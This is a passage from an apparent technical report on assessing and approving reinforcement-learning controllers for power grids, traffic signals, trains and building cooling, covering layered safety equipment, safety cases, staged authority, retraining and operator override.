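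Tests on ordinary days may not reveal much about such interactions. *PowerZooJax* (2026) provides a simulated network with several controllers and 48 time steps per episode. Under normal conditions, every method had few or no voltage violations. Differences appeared when the permitted range was narrowed to 0.96 to 1.04 per unit:

| Method | Steps with a violation, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| No control | 8.73 |
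| Independently learning controllers with a safety constraint in training | 7.94 |
| Conventional fixed response to voltage | 5.97 |
| Independently learning controllers without the constraint | 4.91 |

The safety constraint made the learned controllers worse in this test. The benchmark also never produced excessive voltage, even with twice as much solar capacity, so it can't show how the controllers would handle a sunny midday.

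Controllers can also interact through demand. Suppose 400 homes share a transformer rated at 1,000 kW. Each home has a 3 kW air conditioner and uses another 1 kW. If the air conditioners run a third of the time at random moments, total demand is about 800 kW. If a price drop or a heat-wave alert then prompts every controller to start pre-cooling, demand rises to 1,600 kW, and the transformer's protection may cut off all 400 homes just before the heat arrives. Pre-cooling is within each home's rules and is the right decision for that home. Testing a single building can't reveal this problem, so an assessor should simulate the whole neighbourhood receiving the same signal. How strongly learned controllers would synchronise on a real network is an open question.

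A compositional proof would combine separate guarantees for each controller into one for the network. This is simple for the transformer. If each home may run its air conditioner only in assigned time slots, and no slot has more than 200 homes, the total never exceeds 200 · 3 + 400 = 1,000 kW. The same argument works for any number of homes, provided that each home's other demand stays within the assumed 1 kW and the controllers' clocks agree. In the linear model, each voltage is also a weighted sum of what the buses supply and consume, so limits on every home also limit the voltages. The drawback of assigned slots is that pre-cooling takes about twice as long and has to start earlier.

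Yuan and colleagues' collective condition already gives a compositional proof of stability for learned voltage control. The proof holds for any number of buses, but it does not cover voltage limits or air conditioners that switch on while the voltages are settling. All of these results fall well short of proving that many learned controllers would keep a full-sized, nonlinear network within its voltage and line limits through outages and synchronised demand. Until such a proof exists, the network company needs enforceable limits on how much power each group of controllers can switch at once.

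## Applying the checks to traffic signals and trains

Shutting down a power grid causes harm, but a car or a train can usually stop safely. Transport engineers can therefore keep the safety functions separate from the software that optimises traffic. Simple, separately approved equipment determines which movements are possible, and the optimiser chooses among them. A learned policy can replace the optimiser without weakening this protection, provided that the equipment doesn't rely on anything the policy has learned. Traffic signals usually meet this condition, as do trains with a driver who watches the track, but driverless trains that have to recognise obstacles with learned software do not.

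### Three layers at a road junction

A phase is a set of movements that get a green light together. The policy chooses the next phase or its length. The signal controller, a conventional roadside device, then sets the lights and enforces the timing rules. A conflict monitor checks the result. MARC (2023), a regional council that coordinates signals around Kansas City, describes the monitor as separate hardware that overrides the controller when it detects an unsafe condition.

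The timing rules protect people who are still in the junction when the lights change. A driver at speed v with reaction time t needs a distance of v · t + v² / (2a) to brake to a stop at deceleration a. Anyone closer than that when the light turns yellow has to keep going, and reaches the stop line within

yellow time = t + v / (2a)

A learned policy should not be able to change how long a signal stays yellow or how long all directions then stay red. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and braking at 3 m/s², the yellow light should last 3.3 seconds. A 6-metre vehicle that enters a 20-metre junction at the last moment needs another 1.9 seconds to leave it, so all directions stay red for that long. Florida's transport department (FDOT) cites the 2009 edition of the US signal manual, which limits yellow to between 3 and 6 seconds and the red clearance to 6 seconds. According to the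 US highway agency (FHWA), well-timed yellow lights reduce red-light running by 36 to 50 per cent.

Suppose a junction has a minimum green of 7 seconds, a yellow of 4 and a red clearance of 2. Pedestrians crossing the side street get 7 seconds to start and 13 more to finish. The main street turned green three seconds ago, pedestrians have begun to cross the side street, and the policy requests a green for the side street. The equipment then does the following:

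1. The signal controller checks that the requested phase is on its list.
2. It keeps the main street green until second 7, the minimum, and then until second 20 because of the pedestrians.
3. It shows yellow until second 24 and red in all directions until second 26.
4. It gives the side street a green, 23 seconds after the request.
5. Throughout, the conflict monitor checks the lights against a fixed table of conflicting movements.

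Each layer blocks different errors:

| Error | What blocks it |
|---|---|
| The policy requests green for both streets | The signal controller, which has no such phase on its list |
| The policy requests the side street too early | The signal controller, which delays the change |
| A fault in the signal controller turns both streets green | The conflict monitor |
| An engineer enters a yellow time of 2 seconds | Nothing, if the monitor checks only for conflicting greens |
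| The policy keeps the main street green for ten minutes | Nothing, unless the signal controller has a maximum green |
| The policy sends more cars than the next street can hold | Nothing |

When the monitor finds a fault, the junction switches to flashing lights. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual* recommends flashing red in every direction. Florida's Department of Transportation requires the switch to happen immediately, without a clearance interval, so even a false alarm can end a driver's green light with no yellow. The safe state therefore carries some risk, and an operator should count how often the monitor intervenes.

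An assessor can check the list of phases without analysing the neural network. A common US layout has eight phases in two groups called rings, with one phase from each ring running at a time. A barrier separates the main street's phases from the side street's, and both rings must cross it together. Only eight of the 28 possible pairs are permitted, so an engineer can inspect them all by hand, and retraining the network doesn't change them.

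### Queues, ambulances and pedestrians

A traffic signal can obey every timing rule and still let queues block the junction. Suppose the next street has room for 21 queueing cars per lane and the light at its far end is red. If one car enters each lane every two seconds, the street is full after 42 seconds, and later cars stop inside the junction and obstruct the cross traffic. If this happens at every junction around a city block, none of the queues can move.

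A runtime filter could prevent this by blocking a green light unless the next street has enough room. With pedestrians crossing, a green in the example lasts at least 20 seconds, and cars may still enter during the 4 seconds of yellow. The next street would therefore need room for 12 cars before the green starts. The filter would also need a detector to measure the queue reliably, because the conflict monitor does not do this.

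An ambulance can request a green that overrides the policy, but it still has to wait for the clearance times. If it is detected 300 metres away, travelling at 54 km/h, it would reach the junction in 20 seconds. If pedestrians have just started their 13-second clearance, that clearance and the yellow and red that follow delay the ambulance's green by 19 seconds. Ten cars in front of it then need about another 20 seconds to move off. Even when the override works as designed, the ambulance's delay depends on a queue that the policy helped to create.

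Pedestrians can wait too long even if the reward values everyone's time equally. Suppose a pedestrian phase delays 20 cars by 25 seconds each, which adds up to 500 seconds, and one pedestrian arrives every two minutes. If the phase runs every T seconds, the waiting time added per second is

500 / T + T / 240

This is smallest at T = √(500 · 240), or about 346 seconds, so the best-scoring policy would make some pedestrians wait almost six minutes. If the reward counted only cars, running the phase would never improve the score. The operator can instead set a maximum wait, such as 90 seconds, in the signal controller. Software can enforce this exactly, as it can a compressor's minimum rest.

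### Building phase limits into training

The signal controller keeps the junction safe even if the policy was trained without the controller's rules, but performance suffers. In the example, a policy trained without the pedestrian rule would act as if the side street would turn green within a few seconds, when it actually takes 23.

Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, let the policy choose only among phases without conflicting movements. A mask then removes any phase that may not follow the current one. If the network gives each phase a score z, the policy chooses a permitted phase i with probability

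e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^z over the permitted phases)

If three signal phases have scores of 2, 1 and 0, masking the first leaves the other two with probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent. The team also used the mask to rule out signal behaviour that road users find stressful. They tested the method in a simulation of a real junction.

*IG-RL* (2020) takes a simpler approach and ignores invalid actions during training, so the policy learns that some requests have no effect. It requires each phase to last at least five seconds but leaves minimum green times for pedestrians to future work. *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2024) builds the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which an action is possible only when the right places hold tokens. It compares controllers by both traffic performance and the number of constraints they violate.

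Two studies from 2026 report large gains in simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a policy that set green times at a single junction reduced average delay by 46.3 per cent compared with fixed timing, and by 34.4 per cent compared with actuated control, which responds to vehicle detectors. The simulation used real traffic demand but no neighbouring junctions, so it could not show whether the policy merely moved the queue to the next junction.

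*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) used the full eight-phase layout, which many earlier studies had simplified. Its policy reduced average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the movement, compared with an optimised actuated controller, which is the more useful baseline for a city that already has detectors.

Evidence from real streets is harder to find. Müller and Sabatelli wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet deployed reinforcement learning for signal control in the field, and the 2026 robustness study still lists obstacles to deployment. So these percentages give a city reason to run a trial, but they are not forecasts of its result.

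### Driving a train and protecting it

Railways separate the two jobs more formally. An interlocking locks the points and signals so that two trains cannot receive conflicting routes. Automatic train protection stops a train from exceeding its speed limit or passing the end of its permitted route. Britain's rail regulator, ORR, describes the purpose of signalling and train control as keeping trains apart and preventing conflicting moves (*SRC Command, Control and Signalling*, 2025).

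Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train within the limits set by its protection system. European railways are still introducing a common protection system, the European Train Control System (ETCS), to replace older national ones. *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), written by EUG, a group of railways that use ETCS, states that ATO "is not a safety critical system" and assigns any safety function to ETCS or other systems. Reinforcement learning is well suited to ATO's task of finding the most energy-efficient speeds that meet the timetable and stay within the ETCS limits.

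The basic braking limit fits into one formula. If a train can brake at a rate a and must stop within a distance d, its speed must not exceed

v = √(2 · a · d)

With a = 0.7 m/s² and 1,000 metres left, the limit is 37.4 m/s, or 135 km/h. If a learned driving function tries to run at 150 km/h there, the protection system applies the brakes, which requires no proof about the neural network. The formula works only if the train can brake at the assumed rate. On slippery rails that allow only 0.5 m/s², the same train would need 1,400 metres to stop from 135 km/h, so real systems add margins for adhesion and reaction time.

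A supplier could therefore change when the train accelerates, coasts and starts to brake, or how it makes up for a delay, without revising the safety proof of the protection system. The proof would need to be reviewed if the change affected the assumed braking rate, the train's length, its position measurement or the interface between the two systems. According to *Automatic Driving (AD)*, from the EU's rail agency (ERA), the train accepts traction, brake and door commands from ATO only when ETCS is in automatic driving mode. A new driving function must not be able to bypass that condition.

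The supplier should also check how often the protection system has to act. Suppose it fails once in every million interventions. If a human driver triggers it once a year and a learned controller triggers it every day, dangerous failures become 365 times as frequent, even though the protection system is unchanged.

The division of duties is also less clear in practice. DB Cargo tested ATO with ETCS on freight trains and found the concept viable, but test drivers had to intervene because of safety concerns and malfunctions. The company concluded that railways still had to clarify which system was responsible for which part of train control. The tests covered automatic driving in general, so they do not show how a learned policy would perform.

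### When safety depends on seeing

Railways distinguish four grades of automation (GoA):

| Grade | Who drives | Staff on the train |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver, possibly with advice from software | Driver |
| GoA2 | Software | Driver, who also checks that the track is clear |
| GoA3 | Software | Attendant, who can take over in an emergency |
| GoA4 | Software | Nobody able to drive |

A 2023 regulation by the European Commission contains full specifications for GoA2. EUG's requirements for GoA3 and GoA4 are for information only.

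Under GoA2, the driver watches for obstacles. An interlocking detects trains but usually not people or fallen trees, so a driverless train on an open line needs another way to detect them. If a neural network does this, its output becomes part of the safety function. A filter can limit the train's speed based on that output, but it cannot respond to an obstacle the network does not detect.

*Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* (Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, 2024) explains why driverless metros, which have run since the 1980s, don't prove that autonomous trains can run safely on existing lines. The metros communicate with special equipment along the track, but an autonomous train on an existing line would have to read ordinary signals itself.

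The team works for the French rail safety authority and assesses a neural network by what the train does with its output. In their example, the train brakes for a person, animal, tree or rock, continues normally if the track is clear, and speeds up to escape smoke. The train still brakes if the network mistakes a person for an animal, but it speeds up towards a rock that the network mistakes for smoke. An overall accuracy figure would count both errors equally.

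*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) raises a related objection, that averages can hide rare situations the software consistently handles badly. Its method, developed with a proposed driverless light railway in Berlin in mind, produces an initial safety case and identifies what to measure.

Separate checks can still catch some errors. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) uses a runtime monitor to confirm signs that a network has detected, but relies on other measures for signs the network has missed. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* describes a contractor's study in which a network proposes that the track is free and a conventional controller checks the shape of the track, including its gauge and curvature. CLEARSY claims that safety then depends only on the controller. This would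 be true only if every dangerous obstacle broke one of the geometric rules, and a person standing between two fully visible rails might not break any.

Rail engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often it may fail dangerously. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue that the learned model's remaining errors must count towards that limit. Suppose an obstacle-detection function may fail once in 100 million hours, and an obstacle appears once in 1,000 hours. The function may then miss one obstacle in 100,000. If the network is allowed half of those misses, showing that it stays within its share with 95 per cent confidence takes about 600,000 independent obstacles without a miss.

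Redundant detectors reduce the required number, and *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) uses them for driverless freight trains. But the calculation depends on the detectors' errors being independent. If they are, two detectors that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 would both miss one in a million. Suppose instead that all the misses occur in fog, which is present for 1 per cent of obstacles, and that each detector independently misses one in ten of those. Both would then miss one obstacle in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

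### What rail regulators ask for

The French authority would not approve a neural network on its own, because approval applies to a whole vehicle or a whole fixed installation. Boucault and colleagues set out four requirements:

- The supplier must demonstrate a level of accuracy for a stated area of use, such as a range of speeds, light and weather.
- Somebody must monitor whether the accuracy lasts as sensors age and the surroundings change.
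- Investigators must be able to reproduce what the software did in an accident, which requires the same version and a record of its inputs.
- Staff must have the skills and tools to question its output.

The team thinks accuracy is currently difficult to prove formally and expects the evidence to be partly statistical. It leaves open how much testing would be enough and how to show that the training data represent the real railway.

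Rail software standards also leave these questions open. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the European standard EN 50716, adds guidance on machine learning but no new technical requirements. CENELEC names four problems that current techniques, or those in development, may not be able to solve: obtaining complete enough training data, verifying the trained software, confirming that it learned the correct function, and dealing with adversarial attacks and missing causality.

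Critical Software, a supplier, reads the current standard as banning machine learning in the software architecture at any SIL. But the draft describes how developers would have to build the model and training software for a function with a SIL, so the ban may not be absolute. A supplier planning such a function should agree on the interpretation with its safety assessor before training begins.

Britain is also relying on existing law. In its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), the rail regulator ORR declines to write AI-specific rules and expects railways to manage AI risks like any other safety risk. By the end of December 2026, it plans to update its guidance on how railway safety regulations and the standard method of risk assessment apply to AI.

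## Approving in stages and re-approving after changes

Rail authorities expect a documented safety argument before they approve a train, and the operator of a cooling system can ask for a smaller version. The operator needs an approval file that explains why the controller is safe enough, and a staged release in which the controller is given more control only as the evidence grows.

### The safety case

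The central document in the file is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts from a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "this room never exceeds 28 °C". It then gives the evidence (proofs, tests and records), the reasons the evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions that must also be true. Without those reasons, an assessor would have to guess why, for example, test results from a month of mild weather are evidence of how the system will perform in July.

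Suppose a supplier claims that the example zone stays at or below 28 °C if it starts at or below 27 °C and the outdoor temperature never exceeds 38 °C. The policy sends a command every 15 minutes, and a timer in the cooling unit starts full cooling if no command arrives for 20 minutes. The argument has three steps:

1. The policy commands full cooling whenever the thermometer reads 26.5 °C or more. The thermometer reads at most 0.5 °C too low, so a zone at 27 °C or above always gets this command.
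2. A cooler zone may get no cooling, and the next commands may be lost. It then warms for at most 20 minutes, to 27.94 °C in the worst conditions, before the timer acts.
3. From there, full cooling keeps the zone at or below 28 °C.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Monitor that would reveal a broken assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy commands full cooling at readings of 26.5 °C or more | Proof by a verifier, repeated with a second tool | The installed network is the one that the tools checked | Comparison of the installed file's digital fingerprint at every start |
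| The thermometer reads at most 0.5 °C too low | Calibration record | It has not drifted or stuck since | A second thermometer of a different make |
| Full cooling starts within 20 minutes of the last command | Bench test with the real unit | The timer works and the compressor is free to start | A weekly test that withholds commands |
| Full cooling keeps the zone at or below 28 °C | Heat balance, and a test in the empty building with electric heaters | At most 38 °C outdoors, at most 3 kW of gains, at least 5.5 kW of cooling | Outdoor thermometer, forecast, and a comparison of predicted and measured room temperatures |
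| Staff can protect people when the heat exceeds 38 °C | A timed drill | Somebody is on duty and receives the alert | A test alert that somebody must acknowledge |

Some of these monitors react late. The cooling unit rarely runs at full power in mild weather, so a loss of capacity could stay hidden until the first hot day. Staff should therefore run the unit at full power and measure its output before each summer, because the zone has almost no cooling capacity to spare when it is 38 °C outdoors. The supplier wrote the case to win approval, so someone else should try to refute each claim.

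### Standards that shape the file

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. Its safety integrity levels are the same ones rail engineers use. The 2010 edition predates most modern machine learning. Its software part mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against that use at every level above the lowest.

That advice matters less if the policy has no safety function. In the example, the safety argument relies on the neural network only to command full cooling at 26.5 °C. The supplier could move this rule into a few lines of separate software that override the policy, develop those lines and the timer under IEC 61508, and leave the network out of the safety argument.

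ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, supports this kind of separation. It sorts uses of AI by how much they can affect a safety function. The lowest-impact category covers AI that is outside the function and separated well enough that it cannot interfere. The report offers only guidance, and ISO and IEC have been developing the TS 22440 series to add requirements, further guidance and worked examples. The series was still in draft in 2025, so an operator should check that a part has been published before citing it in a contract.

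In 2021 the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a learned component. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The method is meant mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. A policy trained in a simulator has no such data set, so the supplier would have to justify the simulator and the reward instead.

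According to CISA and its partners, current international standards for AI mostly suit information technology, not the control of physical equipment. An operator can use the standards to organise a file but must still decide how long each test should last.

### From replay to wider authority

A controller can gain authority gradually without new hardware. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a framework that moves from passive monitoring to guided adjustments and then to autonomous control, while the existing equipment controllers stay in place. They think the most urgent topic for further work is authority limits, fallback rules and handover conditions.

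The table applies this idea to the cooling controller. The thresholds are examples, and operators should set their own before the first stage begins, when nobody is under pressure to continue.

| Stage | Enter when | Stop when | Test of the return to the fallback controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on past data | Every claim has evidence, and the supplier has kept some hot days out of training | A command breaks a proven claim, or the filter would override more than 5 per cent of commands | Feed in faulty records and check that the switch selects the fallback controller |
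| Running without authority | Replay has passed on all the hot days | Inputs are missing for more than 1 per cent of the time | Shut down the software and confirm that the building is unaffected |
| Advice to operators | Four weeks have passed without an unexplained command | Staff reject more than one plan in ten, or stop reading them | Staff run the building for a day with the advice hidden |
| Limited setpoint authority | Staff understand every rejected plan, and 30 bench tests of the switch have succeeded | A room reaches 27.5 °C, or two thermometers disagree by more than 0.5 °C | Cut the network connection once a week while people are in the building |
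| Wider authority | The controller has completed one cooling season with limited authority | A room exceeds 28 °C, or the forecast exceeds 36 °C | Hold unannounced drills, including one on a hot day and one after a power cut |

Replay and running without authority find different faults. Replay can include a heat wave from five years ago, and the supplier can repeat the test after every correction. Running without authority on live data shows whether the sensor readings arrive on time and in the right units. Neither shows how the room would respond to the policy. If the existing controller holds a room at 25 °C and the policy would let it rise to 27 °C, the policy only receives readings near 25 °C. The room's response has to be tested in a simulator before the policy gets any authority.

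When the controller only gives advice, the main difficulty is the number of commands to review. Eight zones with a command every 15 minutes produce 768 a day, which nobody can review properly. The software should instead propose one plan for the day and request approval again only before departing from it. CISA and its partners suggest handling such recommendations through the operator's existing procedure for approving changes. Staff will tend to reject the oddest plans, so good results at this stage reflect the combined performance of the policy and its reviewers.

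A policy with limited authority can move the setpoint only within a narrow range, and the width of that range determines how much time there is to respond after a fault. If the cooling stops when it is 35 °C outdoors, a room at 26 °C passes 28 °C after 48 minutes, while a room at 27 °C does so after 25 minutes. An operator who needs 40 minutes to get someone on site should cap the setpoint at 26 °C. A cap of 27 °C is reasonable only if an automatic device responds within 25 minutes.

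With wider authority, the policy commands cooling power directly and the full safety case applies. The operator can still extend the weather limits in steps. If the hottest day so far reached 33 °C, only proofs and simulations support the policy's control above that temperature, so an engineer should be present the first time it gets hotter. If the forecast exceeds 36 °C, the hot-weather fallback takes over and starts pre-cooling.

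The return to the fallback controller needs its own evidence, because every stage depends on it. Thirty successes in a row show only that the switch fails less than about one time in ten, so the cooling unit also needs its own timer. The tests should include communication faults. Mulayim and colleagues cite a trial in a commercial building where failures often came from communication errors rather than the control algorithms. After a stop, somebody should find the cause before the policy regains authority, even if the room has cooled.

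### A month in one house

Mulayim and colleagues gave setpoint authority to a learned controller and a predictive controller in the same occupied house in Indiana, a 208 m² building from the 1920s. Each ran for about a month, but in different winters. The team compared both with the thermostat following the occupants' own settings:

| | Occupants' settings | Predictive control | Learned control |
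|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2022 to April 2023 | February to March 2023 | January to February 2025 |
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Average indoor temperature (°C) | 19.9 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for the indoor–outdoor difference | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

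The headline saving of 20.9 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.6 to 38 per cent, and the difference between the two advanced controllers was not statistically significant. The second adjustment removes the benefit of just keeping the house cooler, which cuts the learned controller's saving by more than half.

Neither controller could choose a setpoint below 17 °C. The team says this ensured that the house never dropped to unsafe temperatures, but a room can be colder than its setpoint. On a cold day that the team describes in detail, the learned controller generally kept the house one to two degrees below the occupants' preferred temperatures. At night, when they preferred 18 °C, that would mean 16 to 17 °C. The 17 °C limit is also one degree below the minimum that the World Health Organization proposes for the general population.

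The learned controller started by imitating the existing one, which was meant to make the first days safe, but it still let the house get quite cold on the first day. The first of three complaints came the next day. A stop criterion based on measured room temperature could have ended this before anyone complained.

Cost will limit how thoroughly anyone tests a single home. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that another house would take six engineer-days for the learned controller and nine for the predictive one. One engineer-day in the United States can cost more than $1,000, which they equate to several years of energy savings in a typical home. Approving each house separately is therefore unrealistic. A supplier could prepare one safety case for a type of house and heat pump, then check at each installation that the safety case's assumptions hold.

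### How long field trials last

Longer trials are rare. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) found only 12 papers on field tests of supervisory heating and cooling control in homes. For commercial buildings, it cites reviews that found 14 published trials of predictive control and three of reinforcement learning.

*Digital Twins for Thermal Comfort and Energy Efficiency in Buildings*, a 2026 review by Basunbul and colleagues, covers 51 studies. According to Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, it found that only seven of them, or 14 per cent, ran continuously in a real building for more than 12 months, and none for more than 24. Many of these digital twins only monitor a building or predict faults, so the figure doesn't measure how long learned controllers have run, which is probably less.

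A 12-month trial includes each season once. It can reveal a controller that copes badly with the change from heating to cooling, but it is too short to show how the controller performs as equipment ages or tenants change. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues warn that reported savings of 25 to 50 per cent may be too optimistic if controllers drift, equipment degrades or occupancy changes. An approval based on one summer should therefore expire before the next summer unless the operator renews it.

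### Changes that void an approval

The safety case shows which approvals a change affects. If a change breaks an assumption, every claim that depends on it needs new evidence.

Retraining produces a new network, so the proof about the old network's commands no longer applies. The supplier has to run the verifiers again but can reuse the heat balance. If separate software enforced full cooling at 26.5 °C, the supplier would not need a new proof, just as with a runtime filter. If the cooling unit changes but the network does not, the proof about commands still holds, but the supplier must measure the new unit's capacity and test its timer.

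Changing how a building is used can matter even if nobody touches the controller. An office that becomes a training room may have internal heat gains above 3 kW. Switching from heating to cooling is a larger change. When Mulayim and colleagues later reused their predictive controller for cooling in the same house, without tuning, the model wasn't accurate enough to deliver the earlier savings.

Sensors usually drift without any event that would prompt a review. A thermometer whose reading drifts by 0.1 °C a month uses up the 0.5 °C allowance in the example after five months, so the approval should require calibration more often than that. Suppliers can also change software remotely. CISA and its partners advise operators to require suppliers to disclose a product's AI functions in the contract and to notify them of any signs that the AI could act inappropriately. For a learned controller,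 the contract should also require notice before every update.

### Frozen, planned or continuous updates

A frozen policy never changes after approval, so its test results stay relevant for longer and investigators can reproduce any command it gave. It is the sensible choice for a first summer. But it needs the same monitoring as any other policy because the building still changes, and its savings may shrink as the building becomes less like the one it was trained on.

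Under a pre-agreed change plan, the operator approves a procedure for future updates along with the first version. The US Food and Drug Administration already authorises such plans for medical devices that use machine learning. Some ordinary building controls are a modest precedent, because they adjust themselves but the engineer knows in advance what can change. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues mention controllers that retune their own gains when an air-handling unit changes from heating to cooling, and programs that learn how early to start the heating each morning.

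For the cooling controller, a plan might allow monthly retraining with the same inputs and network size. Each new version would have to pass both verifiers, as well as a replay of hot days and a week-long trial in which it runs without controlling the cooling. Staff would keep the previous version ready to restore. Any other change would need a new approval.

Small permitted changes can add up. If each version may change a setpoint by up to 0.5 °C from the one before, twelve versions in a year could change it by 6 °C. The plan should limit the total difference from the version the operator originally approved. It should also add new test days regularly, because a supplier who always uses the same days will eventually tune the policy to pass them.

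A controller that learns continuously can adapt to a building without an engineer's help. Mulayim and colleagues updated their controller's model and cost function every night, and more often on the first day, when the controller quickly gave more weight to comfort. They credit the model's fixed physical structure with preventing erratic behaviour, even when some of its learned values were unrealistic.

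Those values are also the best argument against approving such a controller based on its initial tests. The estimated effect of sunshine became negative, so the model treated sunlight as cooling the house. The penalty on heat pump power fell to zero, and the team had no clear explanation. Most of the values were still changing when the trial ended. The sunshine error may do little harm in an Indiana winter, but in July the model would plan too little cooling for a sunny afternoon.

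Continuous learning can also hide faults. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that an adaptive controller may compensate for failing equipment and so delay maintenance. In the example zone, a policy that gradually learned to run a dirty cooling unit harder would keep the room comfortable until the first day that required the unit's full capacity.

For most buildings, a pre-agreed plan is the best compromise. CISA and its partners also favour regular updates, but they want operators to validate models in simulation before deployment, which nightly learning in a live building doesn't allow. Continuous learning is defensible where independent software enforces every safety limit and the operator accepts the remaining risk to comfort. Even then, the controller should stop learning when a sensor fails or the weather leaves the approved range.

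### Keeping operators able to intervene

Monitoring helps only if staff respond to alarms, and false alarms make them less likely to do so. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. If a monitor checks 20 zones every 15 minutes and wrongly raises an alarm in 1 per cent of checks, it produces about 19 false alarms a day, or 7,000 a year. If each zone has one real fault a year, only about one alarm in 350 is real, and staff will soon ignore them all.

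Alerting staff only after three alarms in a row would produce less than one false alert a year if the errors were independent. Real errors cluster, so the number would be higher. The third alarm also comes 45 minutes after a thermometer sticks, just three minutes before the room in the earlier example passes 28 °C. The software should therefore hand the zone to a fallback controller running on a second thermometer at the first alarm, and call a person at the third. If each handover lasts an hour, false alarms would keep the zone on the fallback controller for about 4 per cent of the operating time.

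To counter the loss of manual skills, CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses. For a cooling controller, this could mean taking a thermometer into the warmest room and comparing its reading with the one on the screen. The logs should also record the controller's actions under its own identity, so that staff can tell whether the software or a colleague changed a setpoint.

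Staff can keep these skills in use by regularly running the building without the learned controller. If they use the fallback controller for two days in every 28, a saving of 20 per cent falls to about 18.6 per cent, but the operator can test the handover and get a fresh baseline for measuring savings. The second day gives the better comparison because the learned controller's effect on room temperature has mostly faded by then. Choosing the dates at random prevents staff from picking only mild weather, although the first such days should avoid extreme heat.

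Anyone on duty should be able to switch off the learned controller without asking the supplier or a manager. CISA and its partners recommend contracts that let the operator disable AI features. They also recommend asking whether the product can work without a constant connection to the vendor. A night porter in a care home, for example, will use the switch only if the instructions are next to it and nobody gets blamed for the lost energy savings.
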